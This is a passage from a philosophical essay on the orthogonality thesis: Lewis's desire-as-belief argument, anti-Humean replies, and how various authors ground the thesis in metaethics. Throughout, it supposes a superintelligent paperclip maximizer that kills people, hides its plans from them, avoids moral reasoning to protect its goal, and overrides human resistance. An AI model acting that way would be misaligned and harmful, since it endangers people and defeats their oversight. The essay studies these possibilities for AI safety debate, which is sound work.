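| The station does not open, but its opening would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The station does not open, and its opening would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before her friend spoke, Anna's credence that the opening would be good was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Her credence conditional on the station opening was also 1/2, because the first two possibilities were equally likely. Afterwards, her unconditional credence was 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, but her conditional credence was still 1/2, because the first two possibilities were still equally likely.

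So if Anna now learns that the station will open, her desire for it must fall from 2/3 to 1/2 according to step 1, but stay the same according to step 2. She has updated her credences by the standard rule, conditionalizing on what she learned. Lewis thinks we should keep this rule and reject desire as belief.

### Replies to the proof

One of the first replies was Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). As Campbell reports, Price shows that the proof does not work against a slightly different view, on which an agent's desire for A equals her credence that A is good *given that A is true*. On this view, Anna's desire for the station would start at 1/2 and stay there after her friend speaks and after she learns that it will open.

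Lewis's version also ignores degrees of goodness. It implies that someone who is certain that a biscuit would be good, and 90% confident that a new cancer drug would be, has to want the biscuit more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If the drug has a 90% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does none, its expected goodness is 900, while the biscuit's might be 1. Broome argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory, and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it.

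Others reject the second step. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that invariance is false in the decision theory Lewis used, which Richard Jeffrey developed. This theory is usually interpreted as measuring how welcome the *news* of something would be. Suppose a football fan thinks her team has an even chance of winning, and values news of a win at 10 and news of a loss at −10. She then becomes 90% confident of a win. If the gap between the two values stays at 20, news of a win is now worth only 2 and news of a loss −18. In both cases the average, weighted by her credences, is 0, the value of hearing something she already knew. The value of news of a win therefore falls as she becomes more confident of it, which invariance does not allow.

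The same paper argues that desire as belief is not really anti-Humean, because it describes only rational agents. Smith's solution to the puzzle, which keeps the Humean theory, also says that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, avoid the contradiction by separating facts from values. Anna's friend told her a mixture of the two. If an agent's credences about values are independent of her credences about facts, and she learns only facts, then desire as belief and invariance can both hold for her desires about factual matters. Bradley and List do not suggest that we can always separate the two this way, but where we can, the result favours the orthogonality thesis. A machine that started out confident that only paperclips are good could learn all of physics and psychology without becoming any less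 confident.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis's proof assumes "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever state the agent is in. On a subjectivist theory, when Anna says that something is good, she means that *she* approves of it, so what "good" refers to can change as her state of mind changes. Lewis's proof does not work against this view. He foresaw the reply and thought it too easy to count as a victory for anti-Humeans, because it does not establish that anything is objectively good. Subjectivism does not threaten the orthogonality thesis either. If "good" means what the speaker approves of, the paperclip system can correctly believe that paperclips are good, and want them for that reason.

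Some of the views Hájek and Pettit describe are less subjective. A consequentialist might say that the right act for an agent is the one that leads to the most good according to the agent's own credences, while goodness itself is the same for everyone. If believing that an act is right in this sense always came with a desire to do it, a machine that knew what was good would want to bring it about.

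*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests other ways to escape the proof, including the reply that the proof applies only to extremely idealized agents. That reply might rescue anti-Humeanism about people, but a superintelligence may be much closer to the ideal than we are.

### The form of anti-Humeanism that Lewis did not refute

Even if the proof is sound, it does not refute the form of anti-Humeanism that most threatens the orthogonality thesis. In 1996 Lewis discussed a view he called Desire by Necessity, on which all rational agents necessarily have the same basic desire, that something objectively good should happen. On this view, V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. An agent therefore desires A exactly as much as she expects something good to happen if A is true. Campbell reports that Lewis called this a "comparatively simple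 and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism and did not try to refute it. Lewis replied to Price that Price's view is Desire by Necessity in other words, and so "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

Campbell thinks Lewis's proof fails and anti-Humeans can rescue desire as belief without accepting Desire by Necessity. He argues that every rational agent may have some standard of goodness by which she measures outcomes, although no standard is shared by all, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. The paperclip system could then be a rational agent whose standard is the number of paperclips, whereas under Desire by Necessity it would have to want the same objective good as everyone else.

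Two agents who both want what is objectively good can still disagree about what that is. Suppose a machine is 99% confident that something good will happen if it fills the world with paperclips, and only 1% confident that something good will happen if it leaves people alone. According to Desire by Necessity, it desires the first to degree 0.99 and the second to degree 0.01, so it will make paperclips. As Campbell reconstructs the view, rational agents must have the same desires if they have the same evidence and also started with the same credences. To show that the machine would spare people, an anti-Humean must therefore add that every superintelligence would form roughly correct beliefs about what is good.

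Desire by Necessity may also have problems. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* equates this view with Broome's and shows that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so a defender would have to give up one of those conditions.

### Whether the thesis can survive without the Humean theory

Bostrom gives several reasons why his thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false. One is that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Most anti-Humeans can accept this, since they do not think moral motivation always overrides other motives. Proctor, for example, says his account is compatible with the view that moral reasons count in favour of an act without being decisive.

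However, this reason does not support the whole thesis. A machine that badly wants paperclips and is slightly averse to killing does not have paperclips as its *only* final goal. If moral beliefs gave every superintelligence such an aversion, the paperclip system as described could not exist, though a machine that behaved almost identically could. Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any goal is possible, which may leave room for this exception. His reason does not answer Desire by Necessity, because on that view a rational agent has no independent desires that could override its desire for the good.

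Bostrom's second reason is that an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own. A brilliant engineer may never form an opinion about whether a painting is beautiful, and a machine could ignore moral questions that made no difference to its plans. A superintelligence might still investigate morality because doing so would take very little effort, but the possibility form of the thesis requires only one possible superintelligence that wouldn't.

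The paperclip system might even deliberately avoid thinking about morality if it suspected that moral beliefs would make it want fewer paperclips. This would protect the possibility form, but not the no-extra-difficulty form if avoiding certain conclusions interfered with its other thinking.

A third possibility is a mind so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Anti-Humeanism is about beliefs, so it would not apply. But a superintelligence must represent the world and choose between plans. If any state that does the first counts as a belief, and any state that does the second counts as a desire, then every superintelligence has both. Bostrom's reason therefore works only if belief requires more than representing the world. He adds the condition that people could build such a mind to pursue any given final goal, which is close to assuming the orthogonality thesis.

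Finally, a machine might lack a faculty it needs to comprehend moral facts fully and be moved by them. A chemist with no sense of smell could still learn which perfumes people buy, which molecules they contain, and how customers describe them. A machine without moral comprehension might likewise know everything about moral behaviour except whatever moves people. This is a good reply if moral comprehension resembles smell in this way. If moral comprehension is instead part of the ability to understand people at all, a machine without it would plan less well.

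### Whether predicting people requires moral knowledge

One objection to Bostrom's last reason is that a machine can't predict people without understanding morality. People would try to stop a machine from turning everyone into paperclips. To defeat them, the machine would have to predict what they would do, which depends partly on what is right and wrong. So it would have to learn moral truths. If these truths motivate everyone who knows them, the machine would then change its plans and leave people unharmed.

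The objection is conditional. If moral truths motivate us, some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, and in particular a superintelligence could not have goals that seriously harm people. A machine that wanted to rearrange rocks on a distant, lifeless planet could remain ignorant of morality, because it would not need to predict anyone's behavior.

The weakest step is the inference that predicting people requires knowing moral truths, since knowing what people *believe* is right may be enough. If a guard refuses a bribe because he thinks taking it would be wrong, his belief explains his refusal whether or not it is true. Someone who already knew exactly what the guard believed, wanted and noticed would not predict his behaviour any better by also learning whether bribery is really wrong.

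Moral truth might be more useful for predicting how people's beliefs will *change*. Knowing which mathematical claims are true helps predict which ones mathematicians will accept in fifty years, because mathematicians are good at finding proofs. If people are similarly good at discovering moral truths, a machine that knew those truths could better predict what people will think a century from now. But a machine that plans to kill everyone next month doesn't need to predict that far ahead. It could also study how people argue and which arguments persuade them, without judging which arguments are sound.

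Even if predicting people does require moral knowledge, the machine would not always need to predict them. Its actions might be too small for anyone to notice, or people might notice too late to respond. It might also be so powerful that nothing people did would matter. Cases where people notice too late may be rare, because hiding a plan usually requires some understanding of the people it is hidden from. But a superintelligence could be powerful enough to ignore people's responses, and one such case is enough for the possibility form of the thesis. The machine might also know morality only implicitly, as part of a model that predicts what people will do, and such knowledge might not motivate it.

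The objection is more serious for the no-extra-difficulty form. If machines normally learned moral truths that motivated them when they learned to predict people, anyone who wanted a paperclip-maker might have to keep it from learning about people until it was very powerful. That would be harder than giving it a goal.

### What anti-Humeans would have to add

Anti-Humeanism says only that a moral belief *can* motivate someone without a separate, earlier desire. To show that no superintelligence could behave as the paperclip system does, an anti-Humean also needs versions of the last three premises of the argument from moral knowledge:

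- Acquisition: every possible superintelligence would come to believe that it is wrong to kill people for paperclips, whatever goal and credences it started with, and would do so before it had killed them.
- Universality: this belief would motivate every mind that held it, including minds very unlike ours and minds that are irrational in some way.
- Strength: the motivation would outweigh all the machine's other motives, however strong they were.

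Refuting the possibility form more generally would require the same to be true of other immoral goals. The acquisition premise must also concern the kind of belief that motivates. If moral beliefs motivate only those who fully understand them, for example, the premise must be that every superintelligence reaches that level of understanding, not just that it answers moral questions correctly.

The acquisition and universality premises alone would rule out a superintelligence that cared *only* about paperclips, but not one that cared a little about people and killed them anyway. Anti-Humeans do not generally think that moral motivation always outweighs other motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they readily accept that people often fail to be moved by their moral beliefs. So most of them would reject the strength premise, and many would reject universality unless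 it allowed exceptions for minds with some defect.

Much less has to be true for the likelihood form to be false. It could be false even if the Humean theory is true, because a desire that moral beliefs produce only contingently would change a machine's behaviour just as much as one they produce necessarily.

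## What published statements of the orthogonality thesis say about metaethics

People who state the orthogonality thesis disagree about how much metaethics it needs. Some declare a view about morality, some deny that the thesis requires one, and others decline to discuss the matter. Critics reply that even those who avoid the subject tacitly rely on Hume, because of how they define intelligence or picture a machine's goals.

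Writers on AI use Hume's name for two different claims, which makes these statements easy to misread. One is the Humean theory of motivation, that a belief never motivates without a separate desire. The other is that reason does not determine what we should want in the first place. In Hume's words, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. A philosopher can accept the second claim and reject the first. Campbell, for instance, defends the view that beliefs about what is good determine a rational agent's desires, but does not think all rational agents must share a standard of goodness.

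### Yudkowsky's two essays of 2008

Four years before Bostrom named the thesis, Yudkowsky wrote about what "right" means and which arguments could persuade a machine. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argues that for every argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not accept it.

Yudkowsky argues partly from the number of possible minds. A claim about *all* minds that a trillion bits or less could specify has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. He also argues from physics. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Engineers could build almost the same mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is. He concludes that being compelling is not a property of arguments but "a property of minds that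 process arguments".

This contradicts the idea that a moral argument could persuade every possible mind, but it does not contradict moral realism. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two reasoners draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Both follow the same rule for learning from evidence, but they started with different assumptions about the barrel, so one puts the probability that the next ball will be red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7. The contents of the barrel are still a matter of fact. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* responds to people who cite the essay as a decisive refutation of moral realism, and points out that Yudkowsky meant it to apply to mathematics and science too.

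The grey man example also proves less than the orthogonality thesis needs. The grey man makes a mind reject one argument at one moment, but the paperclip system has to resist everything that might change its goal and still plan extremely well. If a mind used the same mechanisms for moral reasoning and planning, sabotaging its moral reasoning might also damage its planning.

Yudkowsky sets out his own metaethics in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He thinks the word "right" stands for an enormous computation. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. He compares rightness to the remainder after dividing by five. It is true that a group of 17 objects has remainder 2, even though the remainder is not a physical part of the objects.

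On Yudkowsky's view, the computation that "right" refers to does not take the speaker's current wishes as an input. If a pill made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, and he says that something other than morality would then be controlling his actions. He is therefore a cognitivist. He is also a moral realist in a broad sense, because he holds that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone comes to think. Many realists would want more than this, since human brains determine which computation "right" refers to. Beings with very different brains might use the word for a different computation, which raises the problem of Moral Twin Earth again.

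On this account, the paperclip system could run our computation, correctly conclude that killing people is wrong, and kill them anyway. Yudkowsky says that no moral argument would move a paperclip maximizer, because it has the wrong kind of mind. He reasons from the variety of possible minds to a conclusion about morality, rather than deriving the claim from his theory of "right". Because there are too many possible minds, he gives up hope of a morality that would persuade them all. He had once expected to discover an external morality, "a great light in the sky", and tried to be ready to follow it, but he later decided that there was no evidence for one.

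### Chalmers on Hume and Kant

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He admitted that he had so far largely assumed that intelligence and values are independent. He attributed this view to Hume, on whose account a system could have arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it is. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

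If Kant is right to tie morality to rationality, and intelligence goes with rationality, Chalmers thinks we can expect an intelligence explosion to bring a "morality explosion". The drawback for designers is that later machines might find the values their makers gave them irrational and reject them. But the machines might also have better values than we do.

Chalmers wrote that his sympathies "lie more strongly with the Humean view", but that he could not be certain. He also noted that someone could accept Kant's view and still doubt that intelligent machines would be moral, either because a machine might be intelligent without being rational or because Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. His contrast between Hume and Kant is therefore about what reason requires, and he did not say that the independence of intelligence and values depends on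 the Humean theory of motivation.

### Bostrom's disclaimer, and two readings of it

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory of motivation but "does not presuppose it", and he describes several ways the thesis could be true even if the theory were false. He also avoids taking sides on moral realism or on what reason requires.

Bostrom revised the passage for his 2014 book, but the changes quoted in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) do not concern metaethics. The 2012 version said that every combination of intelligence and goals was possible "modulo some weak constraints", which the book replaced with "some qualifications could be added to this picture". The book's version, as the essay quotes it, also leaves out the phrase about axes along which agents "can freely vary". The essay argues that the constraints are not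 weak, since a small memory rules out countless complex goals, and that they still defeat Bostrom's basic point. This seems too strong, because Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any combination is possible.

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, the legal scholar and blogger John Danaher (2014) says that the Humean theory may be false and that Bostrom "wisely avoids it". He sets out what he calls the motivating belief objection: some true beliefs necessarily motivate, and more intelligent beings have more true beliefs, so there are some goals that a superintelligence must have and others it cannot have.

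Danaher finds some of Bostrom's answers better than others. Bostrom says that a strong enough desire could override whatever a belief motivates, but a staunch realist will reply that moral beliefs override desires. Danaher is more interested in the suggestion that a machine might be very good at getting what it wants without forming true beliefs about morality. He compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors survival and need not produce minds that track the truth. Danaher says he may be inclined to accept some version of the objection, but he thinks its truth is uncertain and the risks are serious, so we should probably proceed "as if" the thesis is true.

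In the discussion of *Superintelligence 9*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter had "the opposite reaction" to Danaher's. The commenter thinks the Humean theory is correct and the thesis should rest on it openly. The commenter argues that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives. So if other desires could overwhelm motivating beliefs, those beliefs simply motivate weakly, and the Humean theory is "close enough to true that it doesn't matter".

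The commenter is right that we would expect a machine with a very weak moral motive to behave much like one with none. But basing the thesis on the Humean theory would make it easier to attack, because refuting the theory would seem to refute the thesis too. Defenders would also gain less than the commenter supposes, because the Humean theory allows new beliefs to *cause* new desires, as long as the two are distinct. So even if the theory is true, becoming more intelligent might usually change what a machine wants.

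According to *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, "popular debate about superintelligence sides with Hume". Bostrom's paper does not side with Hume, though popular debate may. The post also discusses a reason for caution much like Danaher's, which is that perhaps we should assume Hume was right because the danger lies in that possibility, whereas machines that converged on the correct values would surely be friendly.

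The author rejects this reasoning. Rational machines might agree on values that have nothing to do with people, or discover a cosmic purpose in which we do not matter. Trying to make machines friendly might even cause this. To look after us *reliably*, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer. It would then have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents would converge. This is speculative, but it means that acting as if the thesis is true is not obviously the cautious choice.

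### Authors who set the question aside

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, mention the debates over whether morality has a basis in nature or is a systematic error, and say, "We do not wish to enter those debates here." They argue that human values are hard to specify. They imagine a powerful genie who will enforce any moral theory we give it, literally and throughout the universe. If we choose hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each having the same maximally pleasant experience over and over. They think every theory proposed so far would have consequences we do not want, whichever metaethical view is correct.

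Muehlhauser and Helm do touch on metaethics when they say that a machine's skill at achieving its goals does not suggest that it will be "amenable to moral argument". Their claim holds only if such skill does not bring moral knowledge that motivates every mind.

Armstrong also sets metaethics aside. He thinks the thesis is obviously related to moral realism, but that philosophers disagree even about what moral realism means, and no evidence can currently settle their disputes. His own question is mainly the empirical one of which motivations people could actually program into an AI, and he hopes the answer might help the philosophers. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to fail because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. Studying increasingly capable systems might show which kinds of agent moral arguments can affect.

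Armstrong calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view of reason and morality, but says that it uses "normatively thinner" concepts. He remarks that someone who denies moral realism might find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he means his arguments to convince other people too. He argues that a critic who thinks no superintelligence could have a particular goal must believe that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue it, and that no training or evolution could produce one that did. She must also believe that people would fail to build such an algorithm even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive, and that a well-resourced society could not achieve the goal even if it were determined to.

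The last claim sounds absurd if the goal is to make paperclips, but a critic may not have to accept it. Armstrong suggests in a footnote that the designers might be motivated by a threat. If a threat also motivated the society that makes paperclips, its members would want paperclips only as a means of staying alive. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge motivates every mind can agree that frightened people would make a great many paperclips, and deny only that a mind with this knowledge could want nothing else.

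### Naming the views that conflict with the thesis

The Arbital article by Yudkowsky and others is the most explicit about which metaethical views the thesis rules out. According to the article, the thesis seems independent of most traditional questions in metaethics but does "outright contradict some possible forms of moral internalism". The form it contradicts is universal internalism, which the authors call "universalist moral internalism" because they know of no standard term. In their view, modern philosophers seem to use "internalism" for a different claim, roughly that when I call something right, I am partly claiming that it motivates *me*.

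"Outright contradict" is a little too strong for the possibility form of the thesis, because even if moral knowledge moved everyone who had it, there could be a superintelligent paperclip-maker that never acquired any. The contradiction is clearer for the no-extra-difficulty form. Suppose that knowing what is right would help the machine make more paperclips. The no-extra-difficulty form implies that the machine could learn what is right as easily as a superintelligence that someone was paying to make paperclips, and without losing its goal. Universal internalism implies that the machine would gain a moral motive as soon as it understood what it had learned.

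The article adds that its authors know of nobody who has studied the advanced arguments for the thesis and still defends universalist internalism. This is weak evidence, since people who find those arguments convincing are more likely to study them closely. A better reason to doubt universalist internalism is that most moral realists do not accept it.

In reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström says he is "highly skeptical about moral realism". They suggest that people who warn about AI without being moral realists can only mean that extinction is bad "in my ethics", and cannot discuss whether another view is better. Häggström calls this a straw man and says he discusses ethical positions almost every day. He cites Blackburn, who is as sure as some realists are that stomping on babies is wrong, but complained that they do little more than thump the table and say "it is true that" you mustn't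 do it.

Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon are moral realists without admitting it, and says this is "written all over their paper". If he is right, the critics of the thesis have unstated commitments too. His own conclusion does not depend on his scepticism, since he allows that his "Moral Realism Tall Order" might be true and says that it would defeat most of his argument. Dung likewise accepts a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument. The only thing he says the thesis "presupposes" is "an instrumental understanding of intelligence", which is a view about what the word "intelligence" means, not about morality.

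The table sorts the statements by what they say about metaethics. The last column lists undefended assumptions that some of them make.

| Statement | Deciding words | Declared position | Undefended assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No Universally Compelling Arguments* | Compulsion is "a property of minds" | Declares that no argument moves every mind | A mind can reject moral arguments and still plan well |
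| *The Meaning of Right* | Moral judgements are "capable of being true" | Declares cognitivism | None that the thesis needs |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Sympathies "more strongly with the Humean view" | Declares a leaning | Values are independent of intelligence, as he admits |
| Bostrom, 2012 and 2014 | "does not presuppose it" | Disclaims the Humean theory of motivation | Skilled planning can serve any goal |
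| Muehlhauser and Helm | "We do not wish to enter those debates" | Sets the matter aside | A separate utility function contains the machine's goals |
| Armstrong | Moral realism is "contentious" | Sets the matter aside | Pursuing a goal under threat resembles having it as a final goal |
| Arbital article | "outright contradict some possible forms" | Rejects universal internalism and disclaims the rest | None about morality |
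| Häggström | "highly skeptical about moral realism" | Declares a leaning | "Better" means better for the agent's goal, as he partly admits |
| Dung | "an instrumental understanding of intelligence" | Disclaims; grants internalism for argument | Skill at reaching goals does not limit which goals an agent has |

### Whether the definition of intelligence builds Hume in

Most of these authors define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Critics object that this makes the thesis true by definition. One critic on the online forum LessWrong argues that if Bostrom implicitly treats intelligence as whatever produces beliefs but not desires, he begs the question by assuming that becoming more intelligent leaves our desires unchanged. If a man has an overpowering desire for a drug and a medical treatment makes him far more intelligent, we can't take for granted that he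 will want the drug as much as before.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence is controversial, at least among philosophers. Danaher gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational. Economists generally judge people only by whether they have consistent preferences and act on them, so they may consider the grass-counter as rational as anyone else. Bostrom's definition is closer to the economists' view, but it also requires great skill.

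But a definition does not determine which machines people can build. We can define strength as the weight someone can lift, without mentioning height, yet nobody a foot tall can lift a piano. Similarly, we could define intelligence without mentioning particular goals and then discover that every excellent planner cares about people. The thesis would then be false. It is therefore a substantive claim, and its defenders cannot prove it from the meaning of "intelligence".

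Some published statements of the thesis come close to resting it on a definition of intelligence alone. Dung says that intelligence is "the ability to attain arbitrary goals" and that it "places no constraints on what those goals are". The second statement does not follow from the first, because being able to achieve any goal you are given is different from being able to *have* any goal. A good lawyer could argue for almost any client, but that doesn't mean she could come to want nothing in life except that client's victory. Dung also gives a separate reason, from reinforcement learning, so his case does not rest on the definition alone.

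Häggström argues similarly in reply to Müller and Cannon. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and that we may therefore view all intelligence as instrumental. Even if he is right that every mental ability is useful for something, an ability can also change what its owner wants. Someone might learn to listen carefully in order to sell more cars, for example, and come to like her customers.

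Häggström's treatment of value words also looks Humean. He asks whether his Go-playing machine would accept that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. For this machine, he says, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility, so a superintelligence would be too clever to accept the claim. Häggström acknowledges that a reader may call this "an unjustified assumption of subjectivism", and goes on to consider objective meanings for the words. A moral realist can agree that killing everyone doesn't matter to the machine and still hold that it matters objectively.

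Critics who say Bostrom's definition of intelligence assumes one of Hume's claims also need to specify which claim they mean. The definition does not assume the Humean theory of motivation. A woman whose moral beliefs motivated her without any separate desire could still be a brilliant planner, and would then count as highly intelligent. Nor does the definition imply that reason has no bearing on which ends we should have. A Kantian can agree to use "intelligence" for planning ability alone and still hold that intelligent beings with immoral goals are irrational.

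Changing the definition of intelligence would not make a dangerous machine any safer. If we called a machine intelligent only when it had worthwhile goals, the paperclip system would no longer count as intelligent, but it would be just as good at making paperclips. Bostrom focuses on means-end skill for this reason. Muehlhauser and Helm write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence", partly because people tend to associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty. Critics can accept the new word and still doubt that a superoptimizer could have just any goal.

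### Whether goals are a separate part of the machine

A related objection concerns how machines work, not how we use words. If a machine stores its goal in one place and does its reasoning in another, we can easily imagine replacing the goal without affecting the reasoning. Chalmers noted in 2010 that discussions of AI tend to assume a design like this, which he called a Humean architecture. He thought such designs were certainly possible, at least for limited systems, but he did not find it obvious that all AIs would have this architecture, that people have it, or that it would be an effective route to AI.

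Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly assume that a future AI's goals will come from a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world. Armstrong points out that the thesis would be "trivially true" of machines built this way, because we could substitute one utility function for another. But neural networks and human beings do not work this way, so he drops the assumption and tries to defend the thesis for agents that have no clear and separate utility function.

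Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, objects to treating goals as a separate module because a machine may have to learn its final goals. He argues that learning them amounts to reasoning about them. If so, the abilities that make a machine intelligent would help determine its final goals. However, a machine could reason carefully about what its designers meant by "paperclip" and end up with making paperclips as its final goal. Petersen's point threatens the thesis only if reasoning about goals tends to lead to some goals rather than others.

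*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that selection pressure would influence machines' goals, but not towards moral ones. The author accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality, that no argument would persuade every mind, and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But the author disputes that real machines would keep such a goal while they improved themselves and competed with others, arguing that intelligence is not "a neutral engine you can just bolt onto an arbitrary payload".

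Its main reason is that keeping a simple goal would put a machine at a disadvantage. As the machine learned more physics, it would have to keep translating the rough human idea of a "paperclip" into its new picture of the world. It would also have to keep valuing paperclips for their own sake after discovering that it wanted them only because of an accident of training. Meanwhile it would be competing with machines that valued intelligence and power directly and did not have these burdens. The prediction is that those machines would win. The argument draws on the writer Nick Land, who held that useful drives such as self-preservation and gaining resources tend to become ends in themselves.

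Defenders of the thesis can reply that the paperclip system would also want intelligence, as a means of making paperclips. The Arbital article considers the objection that a machine without curiosity would fall behind because it would study only paperclips. It answers that if broader research would lead to more paperclips, a machine good enough at choosing means would know this and pursue it. The essay accepts that a machine can behave this way, but doubts that its goal would survive repeated self-improvement and competition.

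The argument about the difficulty of translation is also weaker than it looks. A machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to decide what counted as intelligence each time its picture of the world changed, and intelligence is hardly a clearer concept than a paperclip. One commenter on the essay doubts that the most intelligent competitors would always win, since ants have been enormously successful without being clever. A machine that had already defeated its rivals would also face much less competition. The author calls this the strongest objection, and answers that staying in control would take a great deal of thought.

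If the essay is right, its argument counts against the no-extra-difficulty form of the thesis. The Arbital article counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve a goal as part of the goal's own difficulty, so any special difficulty in *keeping* the goal would be extra. The argument also counts against the likelihood form, because we could predict from a machine's great intelligence that it probably valued intelligence. The possibility form could still be true, as the essay's author accepts.

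None of this depends on whether the Humean theory of motivation is true. Even if beliefs and desires are always distinct, a machine's goals could drift as it learns, just as people's tastes change with age without any argument. Dung suggests that training may fix an AI's final goals separately from its reasoning even if nothing similar happens in people, who often seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. He adds that if we count only basic drives as final goals, people may be more like the paperclip system than they appear, since nobody reflects on the goal of breathing and decides to give it up.
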